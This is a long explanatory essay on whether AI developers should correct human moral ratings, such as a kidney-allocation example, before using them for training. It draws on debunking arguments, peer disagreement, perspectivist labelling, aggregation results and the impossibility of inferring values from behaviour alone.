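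Novelty is a better sign but still a rough one. A chatbot that flatters its users is new, but people have dealt with flatterers for thousands of years. To know whether that experience is enough for judging the chatbot, we would need to know what people's automatic reactions respond to and whether the chatbot differs in that respect. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, argues that Greene should abandon his notion of an unfamiliar problem.

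Conscious reasoning may also do badly with new problems. Predicting the consequences of talking to an artificial version of a dead mother requires guessing how grieving people will react, and nobody has much experience of that. Sackris and Dale argue that even if dual-process theory is true, we have no clear grounds for preferring one system to the other.

Reasoning does not have to lead to consequentialism, either. Greene himself includes applying explicit moral rules and checking judgments for consistency in the manual mode. For example, a rater can slowly and deliberately apply the rule that nobody should impersonate the dead.

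### How much work does the psychology do?

Berker's main objection is that the argument doesn't need the neuroscience. If we know that personal force affects people's judgments and agree that it shouldn't, we already have a reason to distrust those judgments, whether or not an emotional part of the brain produced them and however that part evolved. He suggests deleting the word "emotional" from the argument, which is just as plausible without it.

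Berker thinks that if we leave out the moral premise instead, only bad arguments remain. One is that deontological judgments come from emotion and so deserve no weight, but a long philosophical tradition treats emotions as a way of noticing what matters. Another is that emotions are mental shortcuts and therefore unreliable. Psychologists can call a shortcut in arithmetic unreliable because they know the right answers, but in ethics the right answers are in dispute.

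He also imagines a brain region that is active both whenever people make a certain logical mistake and when they judge that killing infants is wrong. This overlap alone would not be a reason to abandon the judgment. We would look for some connection between the mistake and the judgment, and if we found one, that connection would be a reason to doubt the judgment whatever the scan had shown.

Greene agrees that nobody can deduce a moral conclusion from science alone, and that his argument does not depend on brain scans. But he thinks the science is still useful when the argument also needs a moral premise. Everyone on a jury may sincerely believe that race played no part in the verdict, and we need a study to find out that it did. Berker allows that neuroscience can provide clues about which features people respond to, so their positions are closer than the title of his paper suggests.

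For a developer, both are partly right. Raters often can't report what influenced them, so experiments are necessary. But once a developer has swapped the patients' home towns and seen the answer change, a brain scan or a response time adds nothing to the case for distrusting that answer.

Lott goes further than Berker, saying that we have to look at the reasons for a moral distinction to decide whether it is justified. Warren Quinn, for example, defended the doctrine of double effect on the ground that using people as means treats them as material for one's own plans, which is inappropriate among equals. If that defence works, it doesn't matter that automatic reactions also push us towards the doctrine. We should doubt the doctrine even without the psychology if no defence works.

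This argument is convincing for philosophical principles but less so for ratings. Most raters click an answer without defending it, so the developer treats the answer itself as evidence, much as a court treats testimony. If we learn that a witness to a robbery was facing the other way, the robbery may still have happened, but that witness's word no longer gives us a reason to believe it did. Lott accepts that science can show people responding to factors they themselves consider irrelevant.

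The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell have proposed a more modest use of Greene's findings. If people treat two cases differently only because of an irrelevant difference, they should stop doing so. Someone who approves of the trapdoor and condemns the push could become consistent by approving of both or by condemning both. This version keeps what was convincing about personal force and drops the attack on deontology. It also closely resembles the invariance tests described earlier, with psychology helping to find the feature that ought not to matter.

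Peter Königs has also questioned how much such findings undermine deontology. A deontologist can give up the distinction between pushing someone and dropping them through a trapdoor, and keep the rest of the theory. Greene grants that his trolley argument allows this, so he also needs his argument about unfamiliar problems.

### Debunking the debunker

Regina Rini raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to debunk some moral judgments and keep others. To show that a psychological process doesn't lead to moral truth, the debunker has to rely on a moral judgment, such as that a patient's home town is irrelevant to who gets a kidney. That judgment also has psychological causes, perhaps a strict upbringing or resentment of other people's privileges. Before trusting it, the debunker must ask whether those causes are reliable, which takes another moral judgment with causes of its own. Rini argues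 that the debunker has no right to simply stop checking the causes of each new judgment.

Developers have to stop somewhere, and it is sensible to stop at a premise the rater accepts, as with an invariance test. The rater's acceptance doesn't show that the premise is correct. A rater who thinks people should look after their own would reject the premise about home towns, and explaining how that belief arose would not by itself refute it.

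The same methods work against consequentialist judgments. If an evolutionary origin discredits a judgment, it discredits these too, because evolution also shaped our capacity for weighing costs and benefits. Singer has suggested that consequentialist intuitions do not seem to be a product of our evolutionary past, which Berker finds hard to believe. A deontologist can also say that counting deaths ignores the relevant fact that the five and the one are separate people, and that a benefit to some doesn't make up for a loss to another. Berker observes that this returns us to the old dispute about which features matter.

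Greene answers that there is a real asymmetry, because people who hit the switch know why they do it, whereas people often follow deontological patterns they cannot explain. He concludes that approval of the switch is not an intuition in the psychologist's sense, because the person is conscious of the rule behind it.

But a rater can know what rule they are following and still follow a bad one. The rater who openly favours people from home knows exactly why they chose B. And a judgment that someone can't explain may still be sound, as when an experienced nurse senses that a patient is getting worse before she can say what she has noticed.

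### Whether deliberation makes people more consequentialist

Greene's asymmetry depends on the factual claim that deliberate thinking tends to produce consequentialist judgments. Some early support came from response times. People who approved of the harmful act in a personal dilemma took 6.8 seconds on average, compared with 5.0 for those who disapproved, as if approving required time to overcome their emotions. But the dilemmas included one about pushing a hated boss off a building, which almost everybody quickly rejected. When the researchers removed cases like this, the difference disappeared.

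Greene and his colleagues then had people judge dilemmas while watching for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. The extra task slowed consequentialist answers but not deontological ones, as the theory predicts. It did not reduce the share of consequentialist answers.

Many researchers have since run experiments that encourage or hinder deliberate thinking. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants. Some studies gave people a distracting task or tired them out first, for example by keeping them awake. Others told them to think carefully, gave them tricky maths problems, or changed how long they had to answer.

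The average effect was g = 0.06, so people with more opportunity to deliberate gave answers that were 0.06 standard deviations more consequentialist. The effect just missed statistical significance (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057). If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the more deliberative group would give a more consequentialist answer than a random person from the other group about 52% of the time.

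Even this may be too high. Small studies that contradicted the theory seem to be missing from the literature, and a standard correction for this moved the estimate to −0.02. Another correction gave −0.11, though that method tends to overcorrect.

Greene has defended the theory by arguing that only personal dilemmas are a suitable test, but studies that used only those dilemmas averaged 0.03. A more serious defence is that the manipulations were too weak. Someone who has to remember a pattern of dots may still have enough attention left to compare five with one, and someone told to think carefully may not bother. The best support for this defence comes from studies that checked whether their manipulation had worked and reported that it had, which averaged 0.11, significantly above zero.

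However, these studies did not differ significantly from the rest, and the 0.11 is not corrected for missing studies. Studies that combined several types of manipulation, which should have had the strongest effect, averaged −0.09. Rehren adds that if most of the manipulations failed, the experiments are uninformative and so can't support the theory either. That is fair, but then they would not refute it. The results also varied a good deal, so there could be real effects in some settings even though the average is near zero.

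Another defence is that dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five are a poor measure of consequentialist thinking. Rehren finds this persuasive but notes that it would badly weaken Greene's position, because most of the evidence for dual-process theory comes from such dilemmas.

*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) describes an experiment by Bago and De Neys that tested more directly what people think first. Participants gave an immediate answer and then a considered one. In about 74% of cases, they gave the consequentialist answer both times, and in only about 11% they switched to it from the deontological answer. So most people whose final answer was consequentialist had already given that answer before they had much time to reason.

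Deliberation may even make people more sensitive to moral norms. Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues use a method that separates this sensitivity from sensitivity to consequences and from a general preference for doing nothing. They found that people became more sensitive to moral norms when they thought about the reasons for their choices. We would expect the opposite if moral norms influenced judgments mainly through automatic emotion.

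### Alarms, compromises and single processes

In a war experiment by Guzmán and colleagues, most people made consistent trade-offs between soldiers and civilians. Greene replied in 2023 that dual-process theory does not deny that people can make compromise judgments. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that this misses their main point. They say that no version of his theory explains why people's compromises were so consistent with one another.

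Greene had earlier compared the emotional reaction to killing to an alarm, which simply forbids an act, and contrasted it with emotions that work like a currency and can be weighed against other things. An alarm that forbids killing civilians can't explain why someone would set the limit at two million. Greene and a colleague later described how the brain integrates emotional aversion with an assessment of the consequences. Cosmides and colleagues find this account too vague to predict how many civilians people would sacrifice.

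The war experiment is strong evidence against the simple alarm version. It is weaker evidence against the integrated version, since a person might consistently weigh an aversion together with a calculation. But if the integrated version is right, and emotion and calculation both contribute to nearly every judgment, a developer can't sort ratings into emotional ones to discount and reasoned ones to keep.

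Researchers usually label approval of the sacrifice "utilitarian" and refusal "deontological", and then treat the labels as evidence of how people were thinking. Quinlan and Cohen argue that this is valid only if people reason in just these two ways, utilitarian reasoning always leads to approval and deontological reasoning to refusal, and nobody makes mistakes. If half the participants approve of hitting the switch, half may have reasoned each way, or everyone may have answered at random.

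They also think dual-process theory is too loosely stated for any result to refute it. This seems overstated, since they then describe several results that contradict its predictions. A theory about averages can also hold despite some wrong labels and exceptions. But a developer who discounts an individual's rating needs the label to be right for that person, and the criticism is hard to answer in that case.

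They describe an alternative theory, which Cohen helped to develop, in which people use a single process to estimate which option has more value, and a reluctance to act makes them slower to approve of pushing. In *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, Dale and Gawronski note that many cognitive scientists have rejected Greene's theory on empirical grounds. A developer therefore should not build a filter that assumes Greene's theory is correct, though this doesn't establish that Cohen's is.

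### What a developer would have to show

In the kidney example, we can't tell from a rating which psychological process produced it, so we can't conclude that ratings for B come from emotion. Ratings for A look consequentialist, because A would gain more years of life, and ratings for B look deontological, because B has a claim from waiting. But a hospital manager might favour B after working out that a predictable queue causes less anxiety and cheating, which is a consequentialist reason. And a rater might choose A because of an immediate, warm reaction to a young patient, without thinking about years of life.

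Knowing the cause of a contradiction can still sometimes help a developer decide which answer to keep. For the rater who unknowingly favoured someone from home, a developer could hide the home towns and ask again. If the rater now chooses A and agrees that home town shouldn't matter, the developer has found a mistake and has a reason to keep the answer for A, since it was free of the influence the rater rejects. The developer had no such reason to prefer either of Ruth's contradictory answers about how to divide surgical days.

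To discount a whole class of ratings, a developer would have to show much more:

- There is a way to tell which ratings the suspect process produced, without looking at which option the rater chose.
- The process affects ratings on this task, and not only judgments about trolleys.
- It leads to mistakes more often here than the kind of thinking that would replace it.
- The developer has applied the same test to the majority's ratings.

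The claim that the process leads to more mistakes is the hardest to support. The developer could compare quick and slow answers on questions where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether to give the kidney to a patient who has already died. Quick answers might do very well on these, but by Greene's own argument, success with familiar problems doesn't show that automatic reactions are reliable with unfamiliar ones. To make the comparison on contested questions, which interest the developer most, the developer would need a view about which answers are right.

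A developer can bring in such a view unnoticed when choosing which class of judgments to discount. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose A and 30 choose B, and half of each group answer within 15 seconds. If the developer removes every quick answer, 35 ratings for A and 15 for B remain, so A's share is still 70%. If the developer removes only the quick answers for B, on the theory that claims about fairness come from gut feeling, A's share rises to 82%. Speed can't justify that choice, because A's supporters were just as likely to answer quickly, so the developer must already believe that years of life matter more than waiting.

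## The case against correcting moral ratings

A developer who removes only the quick ratings for B replaces the raters' moral view with their own. The surest way to avoid this is to leave moral ratings alone. Almost everyone should accept an exception for slips, such as the misread screen, because slips express nobody's view. Ratings that people meant are harder to decide about, and there are four separate arguments for leaving them unchanged.

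### Nobody can check the answers

Conciliationism is the view that people should suspend judgment about a question when they learn that their epistemic peers, people as likely as they are to be right about it, are substantially divided. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, introduces the view with a case in which two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $35 each while the other gets $40.

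When two friends calculate different amounts, the one who got $35 can't fairly reply, "It's $35, so you must have made a mistake." *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (Vavova, 2014) discusses Independence, a principle that forbids this reply. Under this principle, we should set aside our own answer and the reasoning behind it when we judge how reliable someone is on a disputed question. A developer who favours A would violate Independence by treating the rating for B as evidence that the rater is careless.

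The friends can settle their dispute with a calculator. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that no comparable check exists for controversial moral questions, so we can't identify moral experts even if there are some. Sherman (2014) explains in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that if McGrath is right, we have as much reason to suspect ourselves of error as to suspect the people who disagree with us. That would apply to both the developer and the rater who chose B.

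One could object that the rater for B is heavily outnumbered. Cosker-Rowland says that if 19 of 20 other diners also got $35, the one who got $40 has probably made the mistake. But this reasoning, like Condorcet's case for voting, works only if people are usually right, and nobody can check whether raters are usually right about kidneys. Deferring to the majority can also have odd results. Sherman tentatively thinks that human cloning is not wrong in itself. A large majority of Americans in a Gallup poll disagreed, so if he regarded all of them as his peers, he would have to become confident that cloning is wrong.

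Vavova replies instead that we often have no grounds for regarding people with very different moral views as our peers. If the developer sets aside everything they dispute with the rater who thinks people should look after others from home, there may be few moral judgments left for assessing that rater's reliability. The developer can then keep their own view, but they also lack independent evidence that the rater is the worse judge, so they have no case for correction that the rater would need to accept.

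A better reply is that some corrections, such as supplying the right survival figures, don't require superior knowledge of morality. McGrath accepts that bad arguments and financial interests can also make one side less credible. Her argument is therefore a much stronger objection to correcting the rater who believes that waiting creates a claim than to correcting the rater who overestimated B's gain.

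### Dissenters who were right

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued against silencing unpopular opinions. Such an opinion may be true, or it may contain some truth that the popular one leaves out. Even if it is false, people who never have to defend their own view against it will hold that view as a prejudice, with little grasp of the reasons for it.

The campaign against slavery is the obvious example. Sherman discusses David Killoren's argument that many supporters of slavery knew the same facts as its opponents and did not contradict themselves. If Killoren is right, tests for contradiction and false belief would not have flagged those supporters' answers, and a majority vote would have discarded the abolitionists' answers wherever those supporters outnumbered them. Sherman objects that widespread misinformation about race helped sustain slavery in the American South, which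 supports checking facts. The abolitionists also had good reason to trust their judgment over their opponents', because many people were profiting from the slave trade.

Sherman also doubts that most people who knew about slavery in the Americas approved of it, because enslaved people were often the majority where it existed. Whether the abolitionists were a minority therefore depends on whom we count. Similarly, a developer could collect thousands of ratings about kidneys without asking anyone who has been on dialysis.

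This history shows that a minority can be right, but not how often. We remember the abolitionists partly because they won, and people who kept defending slavery after most others had rejected it were dissenters too. Mill was also thinking of opinions that other people can hear and answer, and a single B averaged with thousands of A's contains no argument to consider. His reasons support asking the rater why they chose B and keeping the explanation, not just leaving the rating untouched.

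### Raters as faulty instruments

A developer who adjusts a rater's answers by formula treats a person much like a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" to give someone's word too little credit because of prejudice about the kind of person they are. She thinks this wrongs the person as someone capable of knowing things, whatever other harm it does. A developer would commit this injustice by discounting raters because their English sounds uneducated, but not by discounting a rater for answering 200 questions in a minute.

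Economists have had a similar argument about consumers. Some economists treat inconsistency in people's choices as a mistake and try to work out what each person would have chosen without it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes an "inner rational agent" inside each person, with consistent preferences that ordinary psychology distorts. They see no psychological basis for this assumption.

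Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe but unlimited information, attention, reasoning power and self-control. He knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. Infante and colleagues argue that this may still not settle which is better overall. If it doesn't, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent, and Joe has no hidden preference for the cafeteria's manager to discover. A rater who picks A one week and B the next may be like Joe. If so, a developer who corrects the ratings to favor A is attributing a preference to the rater that the rater doesn't have.

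Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. For example, energy companies sell the same product at different prices, and customers confused by complicated tariffs often don't choose the cheapest. We can safely assume that these customers would rather pay less. The rater who misread the screen is similar because we know what they were trying to do, but we don't know this about the wavering rater.

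However, Joe's cafeteria lunch mainly affects Joe, whereas a kidney rating affects patients who may never have been asked for their views. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that the majority in some parts of Europe holds anti-Roma views, which a model could inherit from crowdsourced moral judgments. Raters may be entitled to a fair hearing, but that doesn't entitle them to have a system treat Roma people badly. A developer can refuse to train on such ratings while accurately recording what the raters think. Calling the ratings "noise" would be dishonest, because the developer is rejecting the raters' view on moral grounds.

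### Disagreement without a mistake

Perhaps neither the rater for B nor the majority is wrong, though the arguments so far allow that one of them is. Kölbel's *Faultless disagreement* defends the possibility that two people can hold opposite beliefs without either being mistaken. Matters of taste are the usual example. If Ana thinks liquorice is tasty and Ben thinks it isn't, most people would not try to work out which of them is wrong.

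There is a simple argument that two people can't disagree without one of them being mistaken. Liquorice either is tasty or isn't, so if Ana and Ben disagree about it, one of them has a false belief and is therefore mistaken. A relativist can answer that the same claim may be true from Ana's perspective and false from Ben's, and Kölbel defends a form of relativism. If moral claims work like this too, "B should get the kidney" could be true from one rater's perspective and false from another's.

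The friends with the restaurant bill ought to check their sums, but *Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* (2014) argues that a faultless disagreement of the kind relativists describe never gives either side a reason to reconsider. We may then wonder whether the two sides really disagree. The kidney raters at least have a practical conflict, because the hospital can't give one kidney to both patients.

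One can also accept faultless moral disagreement without relativism. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* (2013) argues that moral realists can accept it if they take "faultless" to describe how people form their beliefs. Two raters might both think carefully about all the evidence they have and reach opposite conclusions. One conclusion would be false, but neither rater would have been careless, so a developer shouldn't call a rater unreliable just because of the answer they chose.

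Relativism doesn't imply that the developer must act on the rating. It applies to developers too, so "we should not train on this rating" could be true from the developer's perspective. Relativism would also protect the rater who openly favours people from home as much as the one who cares about waiting time.

Some disagreements that look faultless come only from raters reading a text differently, as with the birthday joke. In an example from Khurana and colleagues, a remark about taking a "bitch" out might refer to a woman or to a dog. The meaning of "I hate boomers" is clear, but raters can still disagree about whether it is hate speech.

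### Keeping every label

Some computer scientists have turned this restraint into a method of preparing data, called perspectivism. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. In weak perspectivism, researchers collect several people's labels but may still combine them into one. In strong perspectivism, they keep all the labels when they train and test the model. If nine raters choose A and one chooses B, they could put the question into the training data ten times, nine times with A and once with B.

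Basile and colleagues argue that keeping each rater's label avoids presenting the majority's opinion as objective truth and preserves information that developers usually throw away. In one experiment they describe, researchers grouped hate speech labellers by how similarly they answered, which helped reveal the labellers' social characteristics. However, developers need more raters, standard training methods often expect one label per item, and models are harder to score when there is no single right answer.

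The weak version gives dissenters much less protection. One method that Basile and colleagues list is to ask at least 12 people and discard the item unless a statistically significant majority agrees. With 12 raters, two options and the usual 5% threshold, at least 10 must agree. This method discards a question that splits raters 8 to 4, although a developer may need guidance on exactly that kind of question.

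Perspectivists do not claim that every label is a valid perspective. Basile and colleagues expect some differences to come from error, inattention or negligence. They list separating these from real differences of view as an open problem, and ask when it is possible at all.

Keeping every rating doesn't guarantee minorities a fair influence, either. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a proposal for combining answers from the Moral Machine, the online experiment about driverless cars. The proposal represents each participant by a set of weights on features of the people at risk, such as their ages, and then averages the weights. Feffer and colleagues analysed a simplified population of two groups, where everyone in a group has the same weights.

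We can picture each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. If the possible cases are spread evenly in all directions, the share of cases on which the groups disagree is the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. Suppose the minority is 30% of the population and the arrows are at right angles, so the groups disagree on half of all cases. The average arrow then points about 23 degrees away from the majority's, since the tangent of that angle is 0.3 ÷ 0.7. The minority gets its way in 23 ÷ 90, or about 26%, of the disputed cases. If the angle between the groups' arrows grows to 150 degrees, that share falls to about 13%. Even with every rating kept, the minority gets its way in less than 30% of disputed cases, and its share shrinks as the groups disagree more.

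The minority fares even worse if people exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues proved that whatever the minority reports, the majority can answer with a report that makes the average point exactly where the majority wants. If the two groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither could do better by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. To exaggerate this effectively, people need to know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. Paid raters would seldom know this, but participants in a public consultation might.

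Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to exaggerate, but in this two-group model the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Choosing one person at random and using that person's weights would also remove any reason to lie, and would give the minority its 30% influence on average, but that one person's views would then decide how every car behaves.

### When a correction is worth the risk

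Leaving a rating alone can also do harm, so a developer needs a way to compare the two risks. Suppose a rating is an error with probability *p* and a sound dissent with probability 1 − *p*, and that keeping an error does harm *K* while overriding a sound dissent does harm *D*. A reasonable rule is to correct the rating only if the expected harm of keeping it, *pK*, exceeds the expected harm of correcting it, (1 − *p*)*D*. This is the same as requiring *p* > *D* ÷ (*K* + *D*).

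The costs in this table are invented. The second and third rows concern a chatbot's advice about giving an adult's painkiller to a toddler.

| Suspect rating | Cost of keeping an error | Cost of overriding a sound dissent | Correct if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| B should get the kidney; most say A | 3 | 9 | 75% |
| The advice is acceptable; most say harmful | 20 | 5 | 20% |
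| The advice is harmful; most say acceptable | 5 | 20 | 80% |

If the advice is dangerous, a child could be poisoned if a chatbot gives it, so a modest suspicion that an "acceptable" rating is wrong is enough to justify correcting it. The developer should be much more reluctant to correct a "harmful" rating of the same advice, because keeping a wrong one only deprives some parents of useful advice, while overriding a correct one could kill a child.

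The threshold depends on how many times worse one mistake is than the other, not on how high the stakes are. If both mistakes in a given row were ten times as bad, the percentage would stay the same.

The rule still requires a moral judgment about how bad it is to pass over a patient who has waited seven years. It also requires "error" to mean something more definite than disagreeing with the developer, such as a slip or a false belief that changed the answer. A legitimate disagreement counts as sound dissent here, whichever side the developer is on. Where people dispute how serious the harms are, the developer can try several values. If the harm of overriding a sound rating for B could be anything from 3 to 9, the threshold lies between 50% and 75%. The developer would then leave the rating alone at a 40% chance of error and correct it at 90%, whichever of these estimates is used.

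### Milder responses than deletion

Asking the rater again is often the best response. Suppose a developer has 100 suspect ratings for B, of which 60 are errors and 40 are sound, but can't tell which are which. With the costs in the table, keeping them all costs 60 × 3 = 180 and overriding them all costs 40 × 9 = 360. Suppose also that, when asked again, 70% of the mistaken raters change their answers and so do 5% of the others. If the developer accepts all the new answers, 42 errors are corrected, 18 remain, and 2 sound ratings are lost. The cost is then 18 × 3 + 2 × 9 = 72, which is 108 less than keeping all the original ratings, so asking again is worthwhile if the 100 extra questions cost less than 108 in total.

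Repeating the question works well for slips but less well for a steady bias, such as the unnoticed pull of a home town.

Reducing a rating's weight is a possible compromise, but it is the best choice only if harm rises faster than in proportion to weight, for example because a small distortion matters little and a large one matters a great deal. If harm rises in proportion to weight, halving the weight of all 100 ratings produces a total harm of 270, which is worse than leaving them alone. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lowered the influence of answers that an AI model suspected of bias, though it tested this on questions with known answers.

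The developer could instead record B as a separate view, along with the rater's reason that waiting creates a claim. A chatbot could then explain both sides to a user who asks how hospitals should allocate kidneys. This is less useful to the hospital, which still has to choose a patient. Khurana and colleagues also warn that a response listing every perspective could overwhelm users, and they don't settle how far to include an opinion that only one person holds.

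The developer may not be the right person to decide a question like kidney allocation, and could refer it to a public process that includes patients, donors and doctors. Feffer and colleagues cite research suggesting that discussion combined with voting can produce better results than voting alone. One established format is the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. This is far too slow for judging a rude joke, but more reasonable for a rule about kidneys, which may affect patients for years. The organisers should collect private answers before any open discussion, because some people will be too intimidated to disagree with the majority openly.

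## Whether ratings alone can separate bias from values

Ratings alone can reveal some mistakes, but they can't always separate bias from sound dissent. Slips and wavering show up when people answer the same question again and give different answers. If a rater steadily favours Patient B, however, no number of further ratings from that person can show whether the preference is a bias. Somebody has to add a normative assumption, a premise about what people ought to value or ignore.

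### Many explanations for one pattern of choices

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what people want from what they do. Most assume that people choose what they want most, apart from some random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if people also make systematic mistakes and the observer doesn't know which ones.

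One model describes a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, scores each action in each situation by how much the person values it. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense and biases. It produces a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π and has to work out both p and R, which is like knowing that two numbers add up to 10 and having to say what they are.

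Suppose a rater always gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer. Here are four explanations:

| Explanation | What the rater values (R) | How the rater chooses (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Giving priority to long waits | Picks the option they value most |
| Biased | Years of life gained | Feels sorry for whoever has waited longer and picks that patient, whatever they value |
| Perverse | Giving priority to short waits | Picks the option they value least |
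| Empty | Nothing | Follows the rule "longest wait first" |

Patient A has waited one year for a kidney and patient B has waited seven. The rational rater scores them 1 and 7 and picks the patient with the higher score, B. The perverse rater scores them −1 and −7 and picks the patient with the lower score, also B. The biased rater thinks A should have the kidney but chooses B.

More ratings won't help, because all four explanations predict the same choice for every pair of patients. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and so has nothing more to learn from watching. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any values. The proof is trivial, because the planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless.

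Asking the rater does not solve the problem on its own, because the answers are also behaviour that we have to interpret. In the blog post *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong imagines someone who says they are happy when they receive a sword and unhappy when they receive an iPhone. This person may prefer the sword and say so, or they may prefer the sword, want to lie about it, and be very bad at lying. We rightly ignore the second explanation, but only because we assume that people usually mean what they say.

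### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. It seems as if this rule should at least eliminate the perverse rater. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has p and R can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short instruction. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
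2. The empty explanation is the policy plus an instruction to ignore all values. It is barely more complex than the policy, so it is among the simplest explanations.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of R and another in front of p reverses the person's values and leaves their behaviour unchanged. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so any set of values is about as simple as its exact opposite.
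4. The explanation most people would find reasonable is probably more complex than the empty one, because it must specify how strongly each bias affects each choice.

The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. Step 4 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people from different cultures disagree about what is irrational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer values from behaviour. These points aren't conclusive, because the reasonable explanation could be complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. But then its opposite would be only a few characters longer, and might be shorter in another programming language.

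Ties like this matter less in physics, where two theories that agree about everything we could ever observe also make the same predictions. A developer has to decide what the system should do, as well as predict what the rater will say, and the two explanations lead to different decisions. A system built for someone who values waiting time would give B the kidney, while one that corrects for misplaced sympathy would give it to A.

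Knowing how a person reasoned might help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who stays in a hand instead of folding. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he is ahead. She reasons differently in each case, so a record of her reasoning could reveal what she wants. But to read that record from her brain, we would first have to know which parts represent the cards, the money and the opponent, and that also takes interpretation.

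### What experiments can add

Experiments can sometimes separate explanations that observation alone can't. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users who try several options and gradually learn which work best. Suppose a chatbot answers correctly 40% of the time, and a user mistakes half of its wrong answers for correct ones. The chatbot then seems correct to that user 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6), so the user behaves exactly like someone with perfect judgment whose chatbot really is correct 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can't distinguish these two users better than by random guessing, no matter how long they watch.

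The result is more encouraging for confirmation bias, in which users dismiss more failures the more they already trust an option. If an experimenter makes a favourite option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user abandons it and a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. In one set of simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to classify about 95% of users correctly. Biechy and colleagues say the method would be far too disruptive for real users. It also works only for biases of the kind they modelled, and cannot detect bias in a user who recognises every failure but overlooks some successes.

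In these simulations, each option has a true success rate, and the biased user is wrong about it. There is no comparable fact about how much seven years of waiting should count, or at least none that anyone can look up. The experiments are therefore a more sophisticated way to look for false beliefs, but they don't remove the need for a moral premise in the kidney case.

### Dividing a rating into parts

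Statisticians instead ask how much of the variation in ratings comes from the cases, from the raters and from chance. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a five-part model and illustrate most of its parts with people judging whether a remark is offensive.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| μ_j | The shared answer for case j | Most people's understanding of a remark |
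| δ_ij | Rater i's own stable interpretation of case j | One rater always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does |
| β_j | Difficulty of case j for everyone | "Oh, that's just perfect" may or may not be sarcastic |
| ρ_i | Rater i's general tendency across cases | A rater who thinks sarcasm is offensive keeps failing to notice it |
| σ_ijt | Momentary noise on occasion t | A tired rater gives an answer they would not normally give |

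In the simplest version, each case has one correct answer, μ_j, and a rating is μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt. The fuller version replaces μ_j with μ_j + δ_ij, so the correct answer can differ between raters. When raters choose between categories instead of giving a number, these terms together determine the probability of each category.

In an invented example, Hana and Diego rate the claim of an older patient who has waited longer than a younger patient, from 0 (no claim) to 10 (a decisive claim). The older patient has waited six years longer in one case and one year longer in the other. Both raters judge both cases on Monday and again on Friday.

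| Rater | Extra wait | Monday | Friday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | Six years | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Hana | One year | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Diego | Six years | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Diego | One year | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The average of all eight ratings is 5. Ratings for the six-year case average 1 point higher than that, and Hana's ratings average 2 points higher. Together these would put Hana at 8 for the six-year case, but her average for it is 9, so the extra point is specific to her view of this case. On Monday she rated the case 1 point below that average. Her Monday rating is therefore 5 + 1 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 8.

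The final −1 is momentary noise, and only the repeated question reveals it, because Monday's ratings alone can't show whether Hana's 8 was her usual answer. Hana may have changed her mind on Wednesday, so the noise isn't necessarily carelessness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that someone with no view at all can behave just like someone whose view is very unstable, so sorting people into these groups is a matter of interpretation.

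The other parts are harder to identify. If the six-year case has a single correct answer of 6, the average of the two raters' answers, Hana overrates the claim by 3 points and Diego underrates it by 3. If each rater has their own correct answer, Hana's is 9 and Diego's is 3, and neither is biased. A third possibility is that both feel too much sympathy for people who have waited a long time, in which case even 6 is too high. All three accounts fit the eight numbers equally well. Asking Hana every week for a year would give a more precise average, but we still couldn't tell which account is right.

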